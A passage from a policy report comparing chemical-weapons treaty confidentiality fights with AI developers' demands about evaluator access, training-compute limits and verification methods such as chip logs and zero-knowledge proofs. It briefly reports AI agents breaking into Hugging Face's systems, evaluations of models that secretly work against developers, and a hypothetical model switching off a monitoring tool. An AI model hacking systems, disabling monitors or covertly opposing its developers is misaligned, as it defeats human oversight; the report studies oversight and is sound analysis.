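The United States also set a precedent at its military sites, where most of the early inspections took place. American officials limited how many chemical shells inspectors could tag, and Russia and South Korea repeated the American arguments almost word for word. The Americans also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, and India later objected to weighing too. These disputes, though not about trade secrets, show how quickly governments could copy each other's exceptions.

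Germany, France and Japan pressed for another restriction, a rule letting hosts photocopy inspectors' notebooks, and the OPCW adopted it against the advice of its own lawyers. Soon almost every country was asking for copies. Germany and France also argued that inspectors should be able to read documents at a plant but not take copies away.

An inspector may hesitate to write that his hosts seemed evasive if they can copy his notes, especially since any government can bar him from future inspections without giving a reason. Smithson suggested that inspectors record technical data on standardised worksheets, which the hosts could copy, and keep their impressions in private notebooks. This would protect a company's secrets about as well as letting the hosts copy all the notes, and would do much less harm to the inspections.

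### Whether the protections were worth their cost

The strongest argument for the confidentiality terms is that the United States might have stayed out of the treaty without them. The treaty needed 67 Senate votes and got 74, so it would have failed if eight supporters had switched. The CMA's support also made it much harder for opponents to argue that the treaty would hurt business. Kerry asked Forbes why he was so sure it would hurt the chemical industry when the companies facing inspection wanted it, and Forbes replied that what was good for a trade association might not be good for the country.

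No one can know whether the CMA's support decided eight senators' votes. Dole endorsed the treaty the day before the vote, which may have moved some Republicans, and many senators cared more about national security than about business. The treaty would have taken effect on 29 April even without the United States, because more than 70 countries had already ratified it. By 1997, the industry's support could help decide only whether the United States, with about a third of the world's chemical production, would take part.

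That argument applies to the protections in the treaty itself, such as managed access and the Confidentiality Annex, but not to the limits that Congress added. The CMA's board endorsed the treaty ten days before the Senate imposed its condition on samples and 18 months before the president gained the power to refuse inspections, so the industry was willing to accept the treaty without either. The condition on samples may have won over a few senators, but the president's power and the 80 percent threshold became law long after the vote and cannot have helped win it.

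The evidence is much weaker on how much the treaty's own protections have harmed verification. Nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed because a company covered a machine or withheld a record. Smithson showed that governments were copying each other's restrictions, but did not show that any government had used one to hide a weapon.

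## What frontier AI developers have asked for so far

Companies that train the most capable AI models have been arguing about outside scrutiny since at least 2024, mainly with American officials, the European Union and the evaluators they invite in. Their positions concern domestic rules, EU rules and voluntary promises, and none was a response to a draft treaty. A company that shows its code to an American evaluator might refuse to show it to a foreign inspector. But the disputes show what developers want to protect and how far they will go to protect it.

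### What a developer keeps secret

| Secret | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it |
| Training methods | Ways to get a better model from the same chips and data |
| Data sources | A list of what to collect or license |
| Computing power used | The scale and cost of a model, and hints about the next one |
| Unreleased test results | The strengths and weaknesses of a model that is not yet on sale |
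| Customer data | Who buys the product and for what, and sometimes the customers' own secrets |

The weights are probably the most valuable item to steal, but they lose value when a better model appears. Training methods stay valuable longer because a rival can use them in its next model too. They are also harder to guard, since an employee can remember a method and take it to another company.

Even a figure for computing power can reveal something about a company's methods. Suppose two companies have models that score equally well on the same tests. If one learns that the other used half as much computing power, it knows that its rival has methods or data about twice as efficient and worth trying to discover, even though it doesn't know what makes them better.

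Some of these secrets have little to do with safety. An evaluator rarely needs a customer list to find out whether a model deceives its users. Training methods and test results are harder cases because they may explain any deception. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 report on talks between developers and evaluators, quotes a person who had seen this overlap between secrets and safety evidence lead to arguments and redactions.

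### Reporting large training runs

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that AI developers report their largest projects to the government. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also applies the chemical treaty to American companies. Like the treaty, the proposal used thresholds. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives them as 10²⁶ computing operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of linked chips. Every quarter, companies would report their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then send them further questions.

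A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Clusters don't reach their theoretical maximum speed, so a more realistic estimate is about 29 days, which assumes 40 percent of that speed.

Trade associations objected to quarterly reports. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, supported the aim of safe and reliable models but asked for safeguards and for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports because it thought the department had not justified quarterly ones.

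Quarterly reports can tell the government about a training run months earlier than annual ones. If a company started a 29-day run on 1 September, a quarterly report filed in early July would cover it in advance. An annual report filed in January, with the same six-month forecast, would not, and the government would first hear of the run the following January, three months after it ended. The department could have required a twelve-month forecast instead, but companies in a fast-moving industry would have found it hard to make an accurate one.

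The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The comments are weaker evidence than a developer's own statement because both associations represent many companies that do not train large models.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the strongest public claim that disclosure would destroy a trade secret. The law it objects to is California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to describe their training data on their websites. The description must cover the sources of the data, when the developer collected it and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). Developers must also disclose whether they bought or licensed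 data and whether they used synthetic data, which a computer has generated.

xAI sued three days before the law took effect. Its datasets, it argued, were "valuable precisely because they are not public", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes, the company said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models.

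*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) summarises xAI's two main constitutional arguments: that the law forced it to give up trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the law compelled speech in violation of the First. The Supreme Court had treated Monsanto's secrets as property under the Fifth Amendment in 1984. xAI also argued that the law was too vague, because it asks for a "high-level" summary without explaining how much detail that means.

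xAI's claim that the law is vague is in tension with its claim that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets. As the law firm Goodwin (2026) pointed out, xAI's case depends on whether the law requires companies to disclose secrets, and xAI itself acknowledged that the law does not specify the level of detail. If a company can comply by writing "publicly available web pages and licensed news archives", it reveals almost nothing to a rival. California's attorney general replied in court that the law does not require anyone to disclose a trade secret, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

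In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge noted that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" clearly in its own complaint, and thought the law would probably survive the free-speech challenge, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026). xAI appealed. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP, which supports the law, said it expected the appeals court to rule later in the year.

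Hattingh, a legal commentator, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had meanwhile published their summaries. Their compliance suggests that a developer can satisfy the law without ruining its business, but it does not show that the summaries inform the public much. OpenAI had previously given few such details. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from December 2025, lists the company's five largest public data sources as "Not disclosed".

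xAI was objecting to publication, which puts the information in front of every competitor at once. It might object less to a confidential report to a regulator. But its lawyers have not confined themselves to training data. On 9 April 2026 the company also sued Colorado over that state's AI law, according to Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*.

### The EU code and California's frontier law

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. Under the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list the main web domains they collected from but can give the amount of data in very broad ranges. A voluntary code of practice, published the same month, explains how companies can comply with the Act's other duties. Under the code, developers record details such as the computing power used in training and give them to the EU's AI Office on request.

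OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. When announcing Google's decision, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

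A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models, including source code, and fine companies that do not cooperate. The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets, but the Commission decides what to ask for, whereas the American arrangements leave most of that choice to the company.

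California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They then have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, and an investigator could later check whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

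Anthropic publicly backed California's SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI wrote to the governor asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Granting this request would have spared companies a second set of rules and let some of them satisfy a binding state law by joining a voluntary arrangement.

### The promises of September 2026

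In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which made outside scrutiny an urgent subject. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company and wrote that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company, and OpenAI said within days that assessors should have "editorial independence".

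Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says this access should let evaluators observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk to employees. Evaluators could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

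Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work directly, although it thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the same day, more than 100 researchers called in a letter for evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers. A consulting firm that helps its clients use AI may find this condition hard to meet.

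On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to monitor its models, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to give a board committee responsibility for both. The companies also agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

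The accord gives the auditor no particular access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and is not a law. A company could hire a firm of its choice, show it a few documents and claim to have complied. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but they did not ask for such a law.

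### What OpenAI's assessors can see

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November 2026 and said they supported its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access. The table's quotations from OpenAI and the assessors are taken from that article. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

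| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Four months, on agreed questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
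| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's access includes code, datasets, and the results of training runs with the model's reasoning and rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This is far more than the public sees, and these are among a developer's most valuable secrets. OpenAI evidently thinks it can show some of them to outsiders without their leaking.

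But an employee could learn much more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. She also thought that only two of the four could talk to employees. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so other employees can't report a problem to Apollo without the company's knowledge.

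OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. All of this is reasonable for a pilot. It is harder to answer thezvi's criticism that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Anthropic had described such checks as one purpose of embedding evaluators.

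The approved list also matters more because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators can learn little from frightened employees even if they are on the list.

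### Who controls the findings

The developers promised evaluators more editorial independence in public than they offered in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

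Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a model once switched off a monitoring tool. Apollo cannot publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to disclose such limits an essential part of the pilot.

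The right is useful because readers can discount a report with large gaps, but it is a poor substitute for the evidence. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm something cannot tell whether it was a serious failure or a harmless engineering detail.

Evaluators also have reasons to be gentle with a company that can stop inviting them. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they finally got, but told Reuters that concern about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right to enter has less reason to worry about deterring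 invitations.

### Rivals, thieves and lawsuits

Developers most often cite commercial value as their reason for secrecy. According to Reuters, they worried that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to competitors, much as chemical companies had worried about inspectors. The remedies under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from being embedded at two developers at once. The second rule would not stop an evaluator from moving to a competitor soon after leaving a developer.

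Security against theft is a separate reason, although companies often mention the two together. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". An honest evaluator can still have a badly protected laptop, and if a thief copied a dangerous model's weights from it, the public could suffer as well as the company. This risk justifies keeping the weights on the developer's computers, but not keeping evaluators away from the model, because Apollo can send questions to checkpoints and study the answers without taking a copy.

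Fear of lawsuits is harder to document as a reason for confidentiality, because a company has little to gain from admitting that its records could be used against it, but the incentive is clear. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, citing about 80 incidents that the attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's report on similar incidents could become evidence, as could a detailed list of training data, since publishers have sued OpenAI over copyright. One of those publishers is the parent organisation of Mother Jones, so the magazine has a stake in the dispute when it criticises OpenAI.

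Confidentiality rules address some of these concerns better than others. A company that fears competitors can usually accept an evaluator who promises confidentiality, and good computer security can address much of the concern about theft. Neither helps a company that fears a lawsuit, because a court may order the evaluator to hand over its notes. OpenAI's terms with Apollo do not list legal exposure as a ground for withholding information, and they bar withholding it merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI could still describe an embarrassing record as intellectual property, and Apollo might struggle to prove otherwise.

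### Where the companies differ

All five developers in the table signed the White House accord, but they had disagreed about most of the rules that came before it.

| Developer | EU code of practice | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Backed SB 53, published its training-data summary, first to promise embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published its training-data summary, promised employee-like access and then offered less |
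| Google | Signed, with a warning about trade secrets | Joined the accord's promise of outside audits |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Sued California and Colorado |
| Meta | Refused | Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a significant positive step" |

xAI and Meta were the most resistant to rules written by governments, yet they accepted outside audits when the company could choose the auditor. Anthropic has gone furthest in supporting binding rules, but it too wanted control over some evaluators' reports. A developer's general attitude to regulation is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will let an outsider publish.

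Microsoft did not sign the accord. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight. His warning applies to the November agreements, because OpenAI chose all four of its assessors.

### A statement on international inspection

In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI projects. They said an international authority should be able to inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and test whether those systems met safety standards. They suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of what such an agency might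 later require.

OpenAI made the proposal more than three years ago, before it had to negotiate with evaluators over Slack messages and redactions. The three founders did not discuss how the authority would protect trade secrets or who would choose its inspectors.

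## Which of the chemical industry's demands would carry over to an AI treaty

No AI treaty with inspections exists yet, so we can only infer what developers would ask for in one. The chemical companies' demands are a useful starting point. A demand is more likely to return if the problem behind it also exists in AI, if developers have already asked for something similar, and if their governments have reason to support it. Developers' demands would also depend on what the treaty required, and several researchers have published proposals detailed enough to show where developers would object.

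### Published proposals for an AI treaty

One of the fullest draft treaties comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any training run above 10²². These limits are very low. By the paper's own figures, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

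Before each training run between the two limits, a government would have to report all the training code and data to an international authority. To protect this material, the draft would have officials read it under supervision, at the training site or through an approved secure system, with a log of who opened what. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, and the authority would have a general duty to protect commercial secrets.

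Other terms would alarm a developer. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each run in writing, at the site, and either could refuse. The authority would also pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both governments, so each country's officials could read reports on training runs by the other's companies. A separate article keeps the models themselves from states that did not train them, unless the owner agrees.

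Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, both sides would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would receive more than 20 such visits a year. But every member of a council, initially just the United States and China, would have to agree to each inspection. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas blocking one under the chemical treaty takes the votes of three quarters of its council. A developer with its government's support would have little to fear from inspections under this draft.

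Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan risks leaking sensitive information and that the political will for it does not exist. Other proposals are less drastic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the OPCW as its model and combines data reported by the chips with audits of large data centres and challenge inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine inspections to the largest clusters to avoid undermining trade secrets. Inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips for tampering with remote monitoring.

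*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. Seven would use on-site inspectors and six would allow challenge inspections, but only four include cryptographic proof of how a company trained its model. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not legal and commercial disputes, which took up much of the chemical associations' time in Geneva.

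### The forecast

"Likely" in the table means that developers would probably make the demand, whether or not it succeeded. The evidence about governments is mostly American and European. Much less is known about how far the Chinese government would go to protect its developers' secrets from inspectors.

| Demand | Does the problem exist in AI? | Have developers asked for something similar? | Would governments support it? | Forecast |
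|---|---|---|---|---|
| A part in drafting | Yes | Yes, in domestic rules | Probably | Likely |
| Minimum information | Yes | Yes | Yes, in principle | Likely |
| Reporting in ranges | Yes | Not directly | Probably, since the EU accepts ranges for training data | Likely |
| Advance notice | Partly | No clear record | Divided | Uncertain |
| A cap on routine inspections | Hardly | No, they have limited scope and duration instead | Doubtful | Unlikely |
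| Escorted access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Analysis on site | Yes, more than in chemistry | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Vetting of inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Compensation for leaks | Yes | No clear record | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Equal burdens on foreign rivals | Yes | Yes, in domestic debates | Yes | Likely |

Developers would almost certainly want to help draft the treaty, and governments would have trouble refusing. Diplomats would need advice from people who had trained large models, just as they once needed it from people who had run chemical plants. But developers may find it harder than the chemical associations did to agree on a common position.

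The demand to disclose only the minimum information is just as easy to predict, given xAI's lawsuit over training data and the terms on which OpenAI admits its assessors. Governments would probably accept it in principle, since EU law already tells officials to protect trade secrets. The disagreement would be over what the minimum is. Inspectors need a reliable total to enforce a limit on computing power, but they need to read the code to enforce a list of permitted training techniques.

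No developer is clearly on record asking to report computing power in ranges. But developers have the same reason to want ranges as the chemical industry had, and a company that had to report an exact figure would lose nothing by asking to give a range instead.

### A treaty limit of 5 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One company uses 3 × 10²⁶ and another uses 8 × 10²⁶. If the declaration form has a range for each power of ten, both companies tick "10²⁶ to 10²⁷", and their reports are identical even though the second company has broken the treaty.

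The form works if one of its ranges ends at the limit. The first company then reports "10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶", and the second has to report "above 5 × 10²⁶" or lie. The chemical treaty's drafters likewise ended a range at 200 tonnes, where routine inspections begin. A competitor who saw the first company's report would still learn little about its efficiency, because the true figure could be anywhere in a fivefold range.

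Even a well-placed break between ranges fails if companies report each stage of training separately. A company could train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, report the lower range, then train it with another 3 × 10²⁶ and report the lower range again. The total of 6 × 10²⁶ would exceed the limit, but the two reports together would show only that it lay between 2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. The company would therefore have to report one range for all the computation used to train the model.

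The company would also be reporting the range itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. An inspector could begin by counting the chips and the days they ran. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster of 100,000 running at full speed would need 58.5 days to reach the limit. If a company can show that it used this cluster for only 50 days, it has shown that it complied without revealing how efficiently it used the chips.

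A longer run is harder to check. Suppose the company trains for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed. It complies, using about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but inspectors who know only the number of chips and days cannot rule out 8.5 × 10²⁶. The company has to convince them that it ran below 58.5 percent of full speed. Its exact speed indicates its engineering skill, much as a yield does for a chemical company, so it would want to prove that it stayed below 58.5 percent without revealing the exact speed.

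The treaty would also have to define an operation. Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which is more precise. Scher and colleagues would count either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Demands about inspections

A developer could use a few days' notice of an inspection to close unrelated projects and restrict accounts, so it would have some reason to ask for it. But a violator could use the same time to delete records or move a model, which would probably leave less evidence than washing out a reactor. A government would want notice for its own laboratories and as little as possible for its rival's, so the outcome is hard to predict.

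A cap on routine inspections would do little for a frontier developer, because a cap helps most where a country has hundreds or thousands of sites. If a country had ten sites for frontier training, a limit of 20 inspections a year would allow two visits to each. Developers have also tolerated outsiders for months, as OpenAI has with Apollo, when they controlled what the outsiders examined. In treaty talks, they would probably try to limit the scope and length of visits before trying to limit the number of visits.

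It is easier to predict that developers would ask to escort inspectors, since they already want to supervise evaluators. Scher and colleagues accept supervised access to code and data. However, their draft would cancel any contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and they suggest that inspectors interview researchers. A developer that wants to approve every conversation between its staff and inspectors would object to both.

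This dispute could matter more than the one over access to computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes six ways of checking compliance. Three depend on monitoring equipment that needs more development, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Some of the methods that depend on people could provide assurance with fairly little preparation, although nobody knows how much assurance. If developers won strict control over conversations, inspectors would lose some of the few methods that are almost ready.

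On-site analysis is even more likely to be accepted for AI than it was for chemicals, because it keeps the model on the developer's own computers. Apollo already works this way, and governments would probably insist on it, since each would fear that inspectors might take its best models to a rival. The draft by Scher and colleagues conflicts with this approach. Inspectors could not remove data themselves, but the international authority could demand copies of a model and test them at its own facilities.

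Companies and governments would both favor vetting inspectors, but vetting could leave too few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Almost anyone competent to inspect a training run has therefore worked for a developer or could soon get a job at one. The American and Chinese governments would surely each reject inspectors with ties to the other country's laboratories.

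### Compensation and foreign rivals

Developers have a plausible legal argument for compensation, since American law already lets chemical companies sue their government over secrets that inspectors take. But the theft of a frontier model could cost its owner far more than the theft of most chemical secrets, and a government might not want to insure against such a loss. Like chemical companies, developers would also have difficulty proving who the thief was.

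The demand for equal burdens is much more certain to carry over. Baker and colleagues cite a report that technology lobbyists helped reverse a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Governments share this concern and would hardly accept limits that did not bind their main rival.

The chemical associations turned this demand into an offer in 1991 by proposing wider inspections. In the case Baker and colleagues describe, AI lobbyists used foreign competition to argue for fewer rules at home. A developer that wanted to help a treaty would have to say which inspections it would accept if Chinese companies accepted them too.

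### Where the comparison fails

Chemical companies no longer made the weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention banned, but an AI treaty that limits training could ban a developer's next product. A developer might therefore raise confidentiality to stop the treaty altogether, and diplomats would find it hard to tell this tactic from a genuine concern about secrets.

The difference is smaller if the treaty regulates the release of models but not their training. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring companies, before they release a new model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Most developers could comply with that rule and stay in business, so their position and their reasons for bargaining over the details would be fairly close to the chemical industry's.

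Managed access also works best when the secret is unrelated to the suspected violation. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, large training runs may use only techniques on an approved list. A company's new technique could therefore be both its most valuable secret and the violation inspectors are looking for, in which case they couldn't check for the violation without seeing the secret.

A limit on operations avoids this problem at first, because inspectors can add up operations without knowing what the company did with them, but the problem becomes harder to avoid as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ in three years. The treaty's authority would have to lower the limit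 to keep up. To know how far, it would need to find out how efficient the companies had become, which reporting in ranges conceals.

A leak from an AI developer would also be more complete than one from a chemical plant. A spy in a chemical plant, like the engineer in the Monsanto test, learns part of a process and then has to make it work somewhere else. Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product and can use it without understanding it. The danger to the public gives AI developers a better argument for tight security than chemical companies had, but developers can also use that argument to justify restrictions that mainly protect their market position.

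Finally, a few companies do most of the frontier training. The OPCW could try to keep plants' names out of its files, but a file on the largest American training run would identify the company to anyone in the industry. Random selection would also achieve little, since inspectors could easily visit every developer. But having so few companies also makes verification cheaper and allows inspectors to stay on site permanently.

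Only a high limit would spare small companies, the group that had the most to lose from chemical inspections. Scher and colleagues want every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many businesses and universities that will never train a frontier model could afford. Like the small chemical firms, they would probably have little say in the negotiations.

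### Technical ways to verify without disclosure

Under an AI treaty, a computer might do some of the inspection and report only whether the company has complied, so the company would need to shield less from inspectors. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but few are ready.

Chips could keep a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. In a version Ansari describes, each chip regularly records a fingerprint of the model during training. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the weights, which changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. Inspectors later choose some chips and a stretch of the log, and the company repeats that stretch of training on a cluster that both sides trust. If the log is accurate, the results should match. The inspectors never have to take the weights away.

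Ansari reviewed 20 hardware measures and rated this one, along with reliable meters for counting a chip's operations, as still needing research and development. The H100 already has counters, but they are designed for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's own software. One estimate in the review is that a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect two to five years of development, after which engineers might adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

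The meter does not have to withstand every attack. A government with a good laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors who examined a sample might notice. A hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture is a greater danger because it would affect every chip. A Chinese inspector would have good reason to worry about such a flaw in an American-designed chip.

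Separate devices could reduce that problem, since both sides could examine them before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors could later compare it with the company's declarations. The gateway is so far a schematic design. Another approach is to measure the power a chip draws, since the pattern varies with the chip's task. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports such measurements from an Nvidia H200, but a frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, and a cheating company would try to disguise the pattern.

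Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get round both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers made substantial progress. Their July 2025 paper had not been peer reviewed, but the 2026 work gives little reason to think the problem has been solved.

Testing a model on the developer's premises is much closer to practical use. Ansari classed physical inspection as possible now, and evaluators already test models inside companies. The main weakness is that a dishonest company could present a different model from the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that closer physical access can often make up for technology that does not yet exist. This is awkward for developers, because a treaty made soon would need more inspectors inside their buildings than one made after better equipment is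 available.

The most attractive substitute for a developer is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for testing a secret model. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model refuses dangerous requests.
2. The company sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them.
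3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the company cannot adjust the model to suit them.
4. The company runs the test and sends the score, with a proof that the committed model really achieved it.

The company can therefore prove a test result without handing over its weights or training data. Liang and colleagues timed the main components of the calculation. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. The figures are encouraging, but they cover only the method's main components, tested on fairly small models and short texts. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture (the general plan of its calculations), which a developer may want to keep secret.

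More importantly for a limit on training, the proof shows what the finished model can do, not how the company made it, so it could not show that a run stayed below 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An earlier system that Liang and colleagues discuss did prove the training itself, but each step took about 15 minutes on a small image-recognition network, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days. They consider it impractical to prove every step of training a large language model with current techniques.

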